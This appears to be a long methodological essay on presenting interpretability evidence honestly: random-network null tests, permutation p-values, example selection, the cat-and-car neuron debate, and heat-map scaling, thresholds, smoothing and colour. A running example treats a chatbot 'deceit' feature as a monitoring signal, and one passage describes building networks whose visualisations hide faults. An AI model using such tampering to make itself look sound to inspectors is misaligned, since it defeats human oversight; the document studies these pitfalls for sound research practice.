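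The evidence for a claim about geography was stronger, but it supported only a weaker version of the claim. Earlier research found that probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160m, a small model, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. It still explained about 38% after random layers. The probe did better after trained layers than after random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. Researchers can therefore write that the trained layers add to the model's spatial information, but most of what a map of the probe's predictions would show comes from the embeddings.

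### Heat maps from random networks

The best-known null comparison in the field comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and made new saliency maps at each stage. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as random numbers replace the learned weights.

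When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights, Grad-CAM maps changed, and so did plain gradient maps, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a classifier. With two further methods, the values lost their original pattern of support for and against the label after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so anyone judging by eye would have thought the maps were still working.

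In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, though the network had learned no connection between a digit's shape and its name. They give a medical example in which a map of a CT scan stays the same even when the network is trained on random diagnoses. Such a map explains nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

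Researchers still use these tests but interpret the results more cautiously. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that two maps can stay similar partly because the structure of the photograph survives the randomising. Some methods still do badly. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps from SplitLRP were almost identical before and after the researchers randomised a network's last three layers, with correlations of about 0.99 and 1.00. That is a strong reason not to use the map to explain what those layers learned. A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task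 at hand.

### Whether a map points to the right place

Chest X-rays allow a different check, because radiologists can mark where a disease is. For one benchmark, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, to measure how closely experts agree. The researchers compared the first group's outlines with the second group's and with heat maps from seven saliency methods.

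Grad-CAM, which had passed the tests with random weights, was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines was still 24% lower on average than the radiologists'. Its most strongly highlighted point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. It did worst on small and irregular findings, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76% lower. One reason may be that Grad-CAM computes a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, so on an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell covers a square more than 140 pixels wide. On two of the ten findings, however, the maps overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists did.

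The classifier's accuracy did not indicate how accurate the map was. For support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, the classifier scored 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the brightest point of the map was on the device only about 36% of the time.

A map may miss the disease because the network relied on something irrelevant elsewhere in the image, which the map correctly shows, or because the network used the right area and the map failed to show it. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations. A hospital can use it to support the statement "these maps often mark a different area from the one a radiologist would", which is reason enough not to let a clinician confirm a diagnosis by looking at the map.

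### Features from random networks

Sparse autoencoders face the same problem as saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several random versions of each model. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest.

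In a common automatic test of feature labels, a language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a label. It then sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the label alone, whether the marks show where the feature fires. When researchers ran this test, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones in many settings, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so that even the same word had no consistent representation.

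This happens because many features from random networks fire on a single word, which makes them easy to describe and check. Their labels can suggest something much more abstract. One feature fired on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark, but its label described nouns for people or bodies with authority over something. In trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, and some still match their labels well. The average score does not show this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something real in trained networks, not that they find nothing real.

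*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the network intact but fixed some of the autoencoder's components at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that uses features to edit what a model knows, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. One restricted version could still learn a good deal through small adjustments, so these scores do not establish that random features work just as well. But the paper also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

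In tests on photographs of birds and everyday scenes, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that some newer measures fell sharply, as they should, when the researchers replaced trained autoencoders with untrained ones or random activations, while other measures barely changed. Before quoting a score to outsiders, a team should check what score a random network or autoencoder gets.

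### The invented feature against 39 random networks

The researchers with the invented deceit feature can now do this by making 39 copies of the chatbot with random weights and repeating the whole procedure on each one, including the search for the most promising feature. Repeating the search is essential because comparing the best of thousands of features in the real chatbot with an arbitrary feature in each copy would unfairly favor the real chatbot, which was the salmon analysts' mistake.

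Suppose that in one of the 39 copies, the best feature separates deceitful from honest passages at least as well as the chatbot's feature does. The appendix to the Dead Salmons paper gives the formula for this situation. With B random networks, of which k score at least as well as the real one,

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1) = (1 + 1) / (39 + 1) = 0.05.

If training made no difference to the score, the chatbot would be one more network in a group of 40, equally likely to finish in any position. Its chance of finishing first or second would be 2 in 40. The two added 1s count the chatbot as a member of the group. Without them, p would be 0 whenever no random network matched the chatbot's result, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

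The number of random networks limits how small p can be. With 39, the lowest possible value is 1/40, or 0.025. With 100, it is about 0.0099. With fewer than 19, p cannot get as low as 0.05, however good the feature is.

A p-value of 0.05 means that if training made no difference, a score at least this high would occur 5% of the time. It does not mean that the label "deceit" has a 95% chance of being right. It also doesn't show how much better the chatbot's feature is than the random ones, so the team needs to report an effect size too. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many labels the team tried. If they tested 200 useless labels this way, about 10 could reach 0.05 by chance, so they need to report the other 199 along with "deceit".

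The choice of null matters most. A network with random weights lacks everything the chatbot learned, including grammar and the difference between a complaint and a thank-you note. A feature for quarrels about money might easily outperform random networks at detecting deceit, because deceitful passages often involve such quarrels. To rule that out, the researchers would have to compare deceitful passages with honest ones about the same quarrels.

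They can therefore put only a modest claim above their figure: "In this chatbot, the feature separates passages that people judged deceitful from honest ones better than the best feature in 38 of 39 random copies. We have not tested whether the feature affects what the chatbot writes."

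## Choosing which examples to show

Once the researchers have a claim they can support, they need to show readers what the invented deceit feature responds to. The usual choice is a grid of top-activating examples, often nine or twenty. Anyone can look at the grid and guess what the examples have in common, but they are a very unusual sample of the inputs that activate the feature.

### What the top of the list leaves out

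The invented feature fires on 400 of 10,000 passages. A grid of the top 20 shows only the strongest 5% of those firings and leaves out the other 380. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026) describes a language-model neuron for the Titanic. The neuron also activates, more weakly, on sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period, so a grid of its strongest examples would make it look much narrower than it is.

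A grid of top examples also cannot show a miss. If a passage is full of lies and the feature does not fire on it, the passage ranks at the bottom of the list with thousands of others. Printing all 400 firings instead of 20 would not help, because the misses are among the 9,600 passages where the feature did not fire.

The strongest example also depends on the dataset, because a search can only find examples that somebody included. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they study animals. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the researcher Binxu Wang calls it tempting, and possibly "a trap", to name a brain cell a "cat neuron" because it responded to a picture of a cat. People chose the test pictures, so they may have left out the patterns that the cell responds to most.

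It is reasonable to start with a neuron's strongest activations when the aim is to learn what it mainly contributes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations each time a language model ran, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that the stronger a neuron's activation, the more precisely a short description captured it. But a company board usually wants to know how far to trust the feature when it fires, so it needs to see ordinary firings as well.

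### The cat-and-car neuron

A well-known grid in interpretability is for neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds strongly to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it in *Zoom In* as a clear case of a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things. They considered whether cats and cars might share some feature, but rejected the idea because synthetic images made to activate the neuron contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

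Writers for a general audience passed this reading on. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* used the neuron as its example and said that, as far as anyone could tell, no shared feature explained the pair. The example also helped shape research. According to Cammarata, it was the most famous evidence for the view that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated things into the same neuron. If that view is right, researchers have to untangle a network before they can study it, and many turned to sparse autoencoders to do so.

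Cammarata has now changed his mind. In a passage of the essay reproduced on the blog thezvi, he describes opening the grid, which he had seen hundreds of times, and wondering for a few seconds what one thing it might show. He saw a V, a shape that fits both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car photographed at an angle.

Unlike "cats and cars", this reading predicts that the neuron should also respond to pointed things that are neither animals nor vehicles, and should ignore animals without a pointed outline. The reported tests fit these predictions. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames excite the neuron, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's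 face or a snail's shell. The dobermann result is particularly informative because a neuron that detected furry faces should have responded to it.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, explains how the synthetic images misled the researchers in 2020. A program that searches for the highest possible activation takes shortcuts, and InceptionV1 had been trained on many photographs of cats and dogs. Whiskers and fur therefore appeared in the images, and the researchers thought the neuron's purpose was to detect them. Cammarata's team has since constrained the program to follow the route that real photographs take through the network. They also look at what inhibits a neuron most, because seeing both extremes narrows down the possible explanations.

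A second example from *Zoom In* followed the same pattern. Olah and Cammarata had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car feature there. According to 高, Cammarata's team traced the connections, switched some of them off, and concluded that the neurons respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera. The earlier pictures showed mostly dogs because dogs were so common in the training photographs.

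Early coverage took the new reading too far as well. 高's article quotes Cammarata as saying that the neuron knows neither cats nor cars. But HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects both, and that the V is the feature they share.

### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look mixed to him.

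A vague enough caption will fit almost any grid of pictures. "Things found in a city street" covers cats and cars, but it is useless because it also covers lamp posts and pigeons, which may not activate the neuron. The V reading is better because it rules things out, including some that do not activate the neuron. Still, a list of striking hits and misses is weaker evidence than a count. To settle the matter, somebody would have to collect several hundred pointed and rounded objects by a fixed rule and report how many of each activate the neuron.

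Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of a neuron, even when part of its behaviour makes sense. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example in which a neuron for pointed objects combines with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. The same neuron can contribute to different results depending on which others are active, and a grid for one neuron contains no information about the others.

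Chris Potts of Stanford University is harsher and considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Goodfire's follow-up is also more guarded than the essay's title, since Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once to a language model's output in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. That supports Cammarata's general view, though it doesn't test the V.

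Whichever side is right, this case shows that specialists can misread a grid. Cammarata helped to write the 2020 paper and, by his own account, had studied the model for thousands of hours before he saw the V, which then took him about five seconds. If the V turns out to be wrong, he will have misread the same grid twice. A board member who has only a caption and two minutes to look is unlikely to read it more accurately.

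The way a team prints its examples can cause the same mistake. Cammarata found a language-model neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. He thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. The Titanic neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often fired just before the word "boat". His tool had used only the text before each firing. Researchers should therefore translate or decode their examples and print the words before and after each firing.

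### When the dataset supplies the meaning

The cat-and-car grid looked like a jumble, but a grid can also make a neuron look much simpler than it is. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied the same 2018 language model as the random-weights experiments. In each of several collections of text, such as Wikipedia and a large set of books, they listed the sentences that activated individual neurons most strongly. A neuron often seemed to stand for a single simple idea within one collection but a different idea in another. The same was true of patterns that combined many neurons.

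A neuron's top examples depend partly on the collection they come from, because each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. For example, a neuron that responds to long lists of names would have team line-ups as its top examples in a collection of sports reports, and cast lists in a collection of film reviews. One researcher would call it a football neuron and another a cinema neuron, and all the examples in each researcher's grid would fit the label.

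The result is now mainly of historical interest, because BERT is an old model and its behaviour may not carry over to current ones in detail. Shone and Dunlap list it among the observations that led researchers away from studying neurons. But a team that has made one grid can still do the recommended check in minutes by making another from a different dataset. If the two grids lead to different labels, neither label is ready for a board paper.

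Examples from a single dataset can also miss a rare response. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, so a set of twenty examples might easily include no tornadoes.

### Silent features and missing concepts

The opposite error occurs when a feature fails to fire on inputs it should respond to. Tian and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They gave a language model a feature's activating examples, had it write new texts with the same properties, and checked whether the feature fired on them. Many features whose examples looked clear and consistent often did not fire. People who compared the texts confirmed that the new ones resembled the old, so poor imitations did not explain the failures. Average sensitivity also fell as the autoencoders grew wider, dividing the same activations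 into more features.

One plausible reason is that dividing a concept among more features leaves each feature covering fewer cases. A wide autoencoder might have separate features for deceit about money, deceit in romance and deceit in spy novels. Each could have an excellent grid of examples, and a board that saw only one grid would expect that feature to detect all three kinds of deceit.

Some units respond to a concept's absence. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 when a photograph has no cat in it and 1 when it does. The photographs that activate it most will show beaches, bicycles, bowls of soup and other things that aren't cats. Nobody would guess from them that the neuron is related to cats, but it would be obvious from the photographs with the lowest activations, which would all contain cats.

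In real networks, the informative examples are sometimes at the negative end. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that helps produce the word "John" only when its activation is negative. It does this both for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. A grid sorted from the highest activation down would leave out both prompts. Even if it included them, a reader would need to look at the output to see that they lead to the same word.

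### Synthetic images and natural ones

Synthetic feature visualisations are made without a dataset of example images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that the program chooses each adjustment to the image using derivatives, which measure how the activation would respond to a small change in each pixel. In principle, this could reveal what excites a unit without the accidents of a particular photo collection, but those accidents can return through the network's training, as the whiskers on the cat-and-car neuron show.

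Judy Borowski and colleagues compared synthetic images with natural photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Natural photographs are also easier to make. However, the test only asked people to tell very strong activations from very weak ones, so it doesn't show how well either kind of image prepares a reader to judge activations in between.

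In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks that behaved normally on photographs but whose synthetic visualisations showed whatever the researchers wanted. This works because a network can process synthetic images along one path and photographs along another. Someone could use this method to make a faulty network look sound. The researchers also found that networks nobody had tampered with process synthetic images very differently from natural ones. They proved that such visualisations cannot be guaranteed to be reliable without strong assumptions about the network.

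Later results are mixed. Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel ran a similar guessing task on nine image models in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), and none was easier for people to interpret than InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that changes in architecture since InceptionV1 have made the deepest layers far more legible. The two findings do not directly conflict, because the first comes from lay participants who had to predict activations and the second from researchers with better visualisation tools and AI agents. Readers of a figure aimed at outsiders are more like the lay participants.

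Synthetic examples can now be text as well as images. The agents in Tigges and colleagues' study wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Writing such passages is a good test of a neuron's description, since a wrong description would be unlikely to produce them. However, the passages would make poor illustrations because they are even further from ordinary use than the top 20. Teams can use synthetic examples to form and test a hypothesis, but a figure for non-specialists should rely on natural examples and clearly mark any synthetic ones.

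### A rule for choosing examples

Most of these problems have the same remedy, which is to decide how to pick the examples before seeing them.

1. Write down the dataset, the number of examples and the method of drawing them. Do this before opening any results.
2. Divide the firings into bands from strongest to weakest and draw at random from each. Bands can hold equal numbers of firings or cover equal ranges of activation. If a few activations are enormous, equal ranges will leave the top band almost empty, so equal numbers are usually easier to explain.
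3. Add near misses, which are inputs that resemble the concept in most ways but lack the essential part. For deceit, one would be a builder who warns a customer honestly that the work will be late.
4. Add silent cases, where the concept is present and the feature does not fire.
5. Repeat the draw on a second dataset.
6. State the rule beside the examples, along with any that the team replaced and why.

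Near misses matter because easy comparisons make a feature look more specific than it is. When Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model their descriptions of neurons, it predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but the non-firing examples were random text. Telling a passage about the Titanic from a random passage is much easier than telling it from one about another shipwreck.

Fixing the rule in advance matters because researchers can still choose among random draws. Suppose 35% of a feature's firings fit its label. A random set of 20 firings will contain seven that fit, on average. If the researchers draw ten such sets and publish the one that looks clearest, it will usually contain ten or more that fit. The label will then seem to fit at least half of the feature's firings, even though the researchers invented no examples and changed no numbers.

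A banded grid takes up more space than a row of perfect matches and is harder to read. Some readers will wonder why the researchers included so many bad examples, which the researchers can explain by stating the selection rule in one sentence.

### Two figures for the invented feature

Suppose people read all 10,000 passages from the invented chatbot and judge 200 of them deceitful. Of the 20 passages with the highest activation, 19 concern deceit. The researchers sort all 400 firings by strength into four bands of 100. From strongest to weakest, the bands contain 80, 40, 15 and 5 deceitful passages, a total of 140.

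Precision is the share of firings that fit the label, here 140 of 400, or 35%. Recall is the share of all deceitful passages on which the feature fires, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Both depend on how many of the strongest firings the team counts.

| Firings counted | Deceitful passages among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 19 | 95% | 9.5% |
| Strongest 100 | 80 | 80% | 40% |
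| Strongest 200 | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Strongest 300 | 135 | 45% | 67.5% |
| All 400 | 140 | 35% | 70% |

A figure might show only the top 20 passages. A board member sees that 19 of them are about broken promises and cover stories, and concludes that the chatbot has a deceit alarm that is right 95% of the time. The passages are real and the percentage is correct, but an alarm that went off only for these 20 would miss 181 of the 200 deceitful passages.

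The other figure also shows 20 firings, in four rows of five, with each row drawn at random from one band. A typical draw would have four deceitful passages in the top row, two in the next, one in the third and none in the last, for a total of seven in 20, the same 35% as in the full set. Below them is a row of deceitful passages on which the feature did not fire, with a note that there are 60 such passages in all. The same board member would now conclude that the feature is related to deceit, that about two in three firings are about something else, and that it misses three in ten deceitful passages.

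The banded figure should also make clear that the feature has some value. Only 2% of the passages in the corpus are deceitful, so an alarm that went off at random would be right 2% of the time. This feature is right 17.5 times as often. A team could reasonably use it to pick passages for a person to read, but would need much more evidence to discipline a supplier or withdraw the chatbot.

Measuring recall takes a lot of work. If the researchers had read only the 400 passages that activated the feature and a random 100 of the 9,600 that didn't, they would have had about a 53% chance of finding no deceit in those 100. They might then have reported that the feature misses nothing. It takes less work to start with deceitful passages that people have collected some other way, or to generate new ones as Tian and colleagues did, and count how many activate the feature.

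Precision also depends on the share of deceitful passages in the dataset, even when the feature behaves the same way. In the corpus, it fires on 260 of the 9,800 honest passages, or about 2.7%. Suppose the company uses it on everyday conversations, where only 20 passages in 10,000 are deceitful. At the same rates, the feature will find about 14 of them and fire on about 265 honest ones, so precision falls from 35% to 5%. The team should print the share of deceitful passages in its dataset next to the precision, and say whether the board should expect the same share in use.

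## Turning activations into a picture

The researchers in the invented deceit feature example have now picked their passages by a fixed rule. For each passage they have a row of numbers, one activation per token, which the board will see as a row of shaded words. Plotting software has default settings for most steps of this conversion, so a team can publish a heat map without noticing that those settings are choices.

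### Scaling

Suppose a feature's activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 on the four tokens of passage A, and 1, 2, 8 and 3 on those of passage B. To shade the tokens, researchers convert each activation to a percentage of the darkest colour. They can divide it by the highest activation in the same passage or by the highest across both passages.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
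| Passage A, activation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Passage A, shade on its own scale | 25% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Passage A, shade on the shared scale | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Passage B, activation | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Passage B, shade on either scale | 12.5% | 25% | 100% | 37.5% |

When each passage has its own colour scale, 0.4 in passage A and 8 in passage B get the same darkest colour, although the second value is 20 times the first. Passage A also looks more active overall, with an average shade of 50% against about 44% for passage B. On a shared scale from 0 to 8, passage A is nearly blank.

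A separate colour scale for each passage is reasonable for showing where in that passage the feature responds most. But readers will compare the colours of passages shown side by side, so those need a shared scale.

A single extreme value can spoil a shared scale. If a third passage reached 80, the peak of passage B would fade to 10%. The usual remedy is clamping, in which the researchers choose a lower limit L and an upper limit U and calculate

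shade = (activation − L) / (U − L).

Activations below L get the lightest colour and those above U get the darkest. With limits of 0 and 2, the tokens in passage B get shades of 50%, 100%, 100% and 100%, so activations of 2, 3 and 8 look identical. That may be acceptable if the label at the dark end reads "2 or more".

Readers cannot work out any of this from the shaded words. They need a colour bar, a strip that shows which colour stands for which number, labelled with units. Activations have no natural unit like degrees, and a value of 8 may be very high for one feature and ordinary for another, so the team could mark the bar with the four bands of firings from its grid of examples. A board member would then see that people judged 80 of 100 passages deceitful in the strongest band and only 5 of 100 in the weakest, which should discourage anyone from reading a pale shade as an accusation.

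### Thresholds

Many figures leave out every value below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, the first two tokens of passage B turn white, like all of passage A, and a reader would think 2, 0.4 and 0 were the same value.

Neuroscientists have argued for years about this practice, because brain images usually show only the places where a statistic passes a threshold. Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to highlight their strongest results and show as much as possible of the rest. They recommend showing results above the threshold in full colour with an outline, and fading weaker ones gradually.

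In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) give an example from a test of attention. The conventional image had one coloured patch, on the right side of the brain, so only that side appeared to respond. When they faded in the weaker results, a similar response appeared on the left. They also drew three other possible maps, including one in which the left side responded in the opposite direction and one that was probably noise. After thresholding, these three maps and the original were identical.

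A hard cutoff also makes a picture unstable. In a group of 47 people, removing one person reduced the number of coloured patches by 25% in one case and increased it by 18% in another, while the faded maps barely changed. When about 70 teams analysed the same brain data, their thresholded maps seemed to disagree badly, but most of the full maps had similar patterns and differed mainly in strength.

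The dead salmon study had a related omission. Its only brain image showed the false activity found before correcting for multiple tests, while the corrected result, no activity at all, appeared only in the text. Taylor and colleagues note that people still wrongly cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable.

The same method works for shaded text. In the brain images, opacity below the cutoff falls with the square of the value. With a cutoff of 3, a token with an activation of 2 would have an opacity of (2/3)², or 44%, a token at 1 would have 11%, and the peak of passage A would have about 2%. The cutoff in a brain image usually comes from a statistical test, so a faint patch means weak evidence. But the cutoff on an activation map is often just a number somebody picked, and a faint word means a weak response, which the researchers may have measured exactly.

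Taylor and colleagues rely on examples like these rather than tests of readers, and a board might mistake every faint patch for a finding. But an experiment on saliency maps provides some evidence that people can discount faint colour.

### An experiment with heat maps, contours and masks

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) displayed Grad-CAM maps in three formats. The heat map coloured every point by its score. The contour map had five lines, like the height lines on a hiking map. The binary mask showed only the areas above a threshold, without distinguishing between their scores.

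Ninety people, 30 for each format, each worked through 60 images. For each image they saw nine versions of one saliency map, with different thresholds or clamping limits, and picked every version that captured a particular object well. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, since format would hardly matter for a perfect fit or a complete miss.

They measured fit as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. When the fit was very poor, the format made little difference. As fit improved, people accepted more of the nine versions. Each extra 0.1 of fit added about 0.85 accepted versions for contours and 0.80 for heat maps, which both show gradations, but only 0.44 for masks, which don't. Zhao and colleagues think people used the gradations to dismiss dim areas around the object, which a mask makes look as important as the rest.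 Contours and heat maps did not differ significantly, but contours took more mental effort.

People were also more forgiving of maps that were too big than of maps that were too small. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the coloured area spilled over the object, and 2.41 when it covered only part of the object. This tolerance was greater for heat maps and contours than for masks. A large, vague patch of colour may therefore seem more convincing than it should.

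In heat maps, the threshold (the lower limit of the colour scale) influenced people's judgements most. When the coloured area extended beyond the object, people preferred higher thresholds, which shrink that area. A team that adjusts the threshold until a map "looks right" can therefore make the map appear to match the object. Fixing one threshold before seeing the images and using it for all of them is safer.

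The experiment did not test whether anyone understood the classifier, and user studies of saliency maps suggest that well-placed highlights often don't help people understand a classifier.

### Enlarging and smoothing

Zhao and colleagues call Grad-CAM maps coarse and low-resolution, but the maps rarely look coarse in print because the drawing program fills in values between the network's scores. If a 7 by 7 grid of scores is laid over a photograph of 700 by 700 pixels, the program has to produce 490,000 values from 49.

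Heatmap software usually stretches a coarse grid of scores over an image by interpolation, which blends each score into the next. If two neighbouring cells have scores of 2 and 6 and their centres are 100 pixels apart, the pixel halfway between them gets 4 and the pixel a quarter of the way along gets 3. The network computed neither value. A contour line at 5 would fall 75 pixels from the first centre, and if it happened to follow the edge of a dog's ear, readers would conclude that the network had detected the ear.

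A cell's position is also less informative than it seems, because the cell can depend on pixels well outside its own square. Colour over the ear, for example, may come partly from the collar. With 3×3 filters, a number in the first layer depends on a patch of the image 3 pixels wide. Each second-layer filter spans three neighbouring first-layer results, so a number in that layer depends on a patch 5 pixels wide. By the tenth layer, the patch is 21 pixels wide. It grows faster in networks that shrink their feature maps along the way.

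The simplest way to avoid false precision is to draw the cells as plain squares, so readers can see that the picture is made from only 49 numbers. A team that prefers the blended version can print a small copy of the squares beside it and state the dimensions of the grid.

Smoothing is a separate step that replaces each value with an average of itself and its neighbours. It removes speckle from noisy maps, but it can also move a peak. For example, smoothing the row of activations 0, 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 0 by averaging each value with those on either side gives 0, 3, 3, 6, 3, 3, 0. The highest value is now in the middle, where the activation was 0. If the team then applies a threshold of 5, the figure will show only that middle spot and neither of the original peaks. Without smoothing, the same threshold would show both peaks.

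Researchers should therefore check that any pattern they mention also appears in the unsmoothed map. There is rarely a good reason to smooth across tokens, because neighbouring words can have unrelated meanings.

### Colour and overlay

A rainbow palette typically runs from blue for low values through cyan, green and yellow to red for high ones, but its brightness does not rise steadily with the values. On a standard screen, pure blue has about 7% of the brightness of white, cyan 79%, green 72%, yellow 93% and red 21%. A smooth peak in activation therefore appears as a set of bands, with a bright yellow ring around a darker red top. Readers see an edge at the ring, although the activation changes no faster there than anywhere else. In a black-and-white printout, the highest point looks less important than the slope around it.

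Palettes that only get lighter or only get darker avoid this. Zhao and colleagues used one that runs from dark red to bright yellow. On a white page, a single colour that goes from pale to dark also avoids it and needs less explaining.

Values on both sides of zero need two colours that meet at a neutral one, such as blue and red with white between them, and the neutral colour has to be at zero. If activations range from −2 to 8 and the software puts white in the middle of the range, white will stand for 3, and an activation of 1 will appear blue, as though it were negative. Setting the limits to −8 and 8 fixes this but leaves most of the blue half unused.

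The effect of palette choice on understanding is less clear. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a strong blue-white-red palette, a softer one called Coolwarm, and Cividis, a blue-to-yellow palette for people with colour-vision deficiency. They asked 455 online participants to look at 16 images with heat maps and judge whether a classifier's label was correct. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, though their average confidence was 73%. No palette did significantly better than another.

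Seventy-eight participants reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. They were about as accurate as the others but less confident, and they found the task harder. Cividis did not close the gap in confidence, which was 0.46 with Cividis, 0.30 with blue-white-red and 0.52 with Coolwarm (0 means no difference between the groups).

I would not drop accessible palettes because of this.

The two larger gaps look unreliable. Differences that size among 455 people should produce much smaller p-values than the paper reports, so the gaps probably rest on far fewer answers. A task on which nearly everyone guesses also cannot show which palette helps people understand. It is better not to rely on colour alone. Printing the activation under the few darkest words takes little effort and works for every reader.

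In the last step for images, the software overlays the heat map on the photograph. At 50% opacity, each pixel is half map and half photograph. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a map colour of 0.6 becomes 0.8 over white snow and 0.3 over a black coat. The score is the same in both places, but the colours differ, and neither matches the colour bar.

An overlay also makes the map seem to have the photograph's sharp outlines, so a vague patch over a dog looks dog-shaped. Placing the photograph and the map side by side avoids both problems, though readers then have to match positions themselves. To keep everything in one picture, the team can turn the photograph grey or draw the map as a few contour lines over it.

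### How pruning decides which graph readers see

Diagrams involve thresholds too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Anthropic's method, reports that an attribution graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. That is too many to read, so the researchers prune the graph.

1. They ignore whether each arrow promotes or suppresses its target, and rescale the arrows so that those entering each feature add up to 1.
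2. They add up each feature's influence on the output along every route, direct or through other features. If the matrix A holds the rescaled arrows, the total is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. They rank the features by influence and keep those at the top that together account for about 80% of it.
4. They prune the remaining arrows in the same way, keeping about 98% of the influence.

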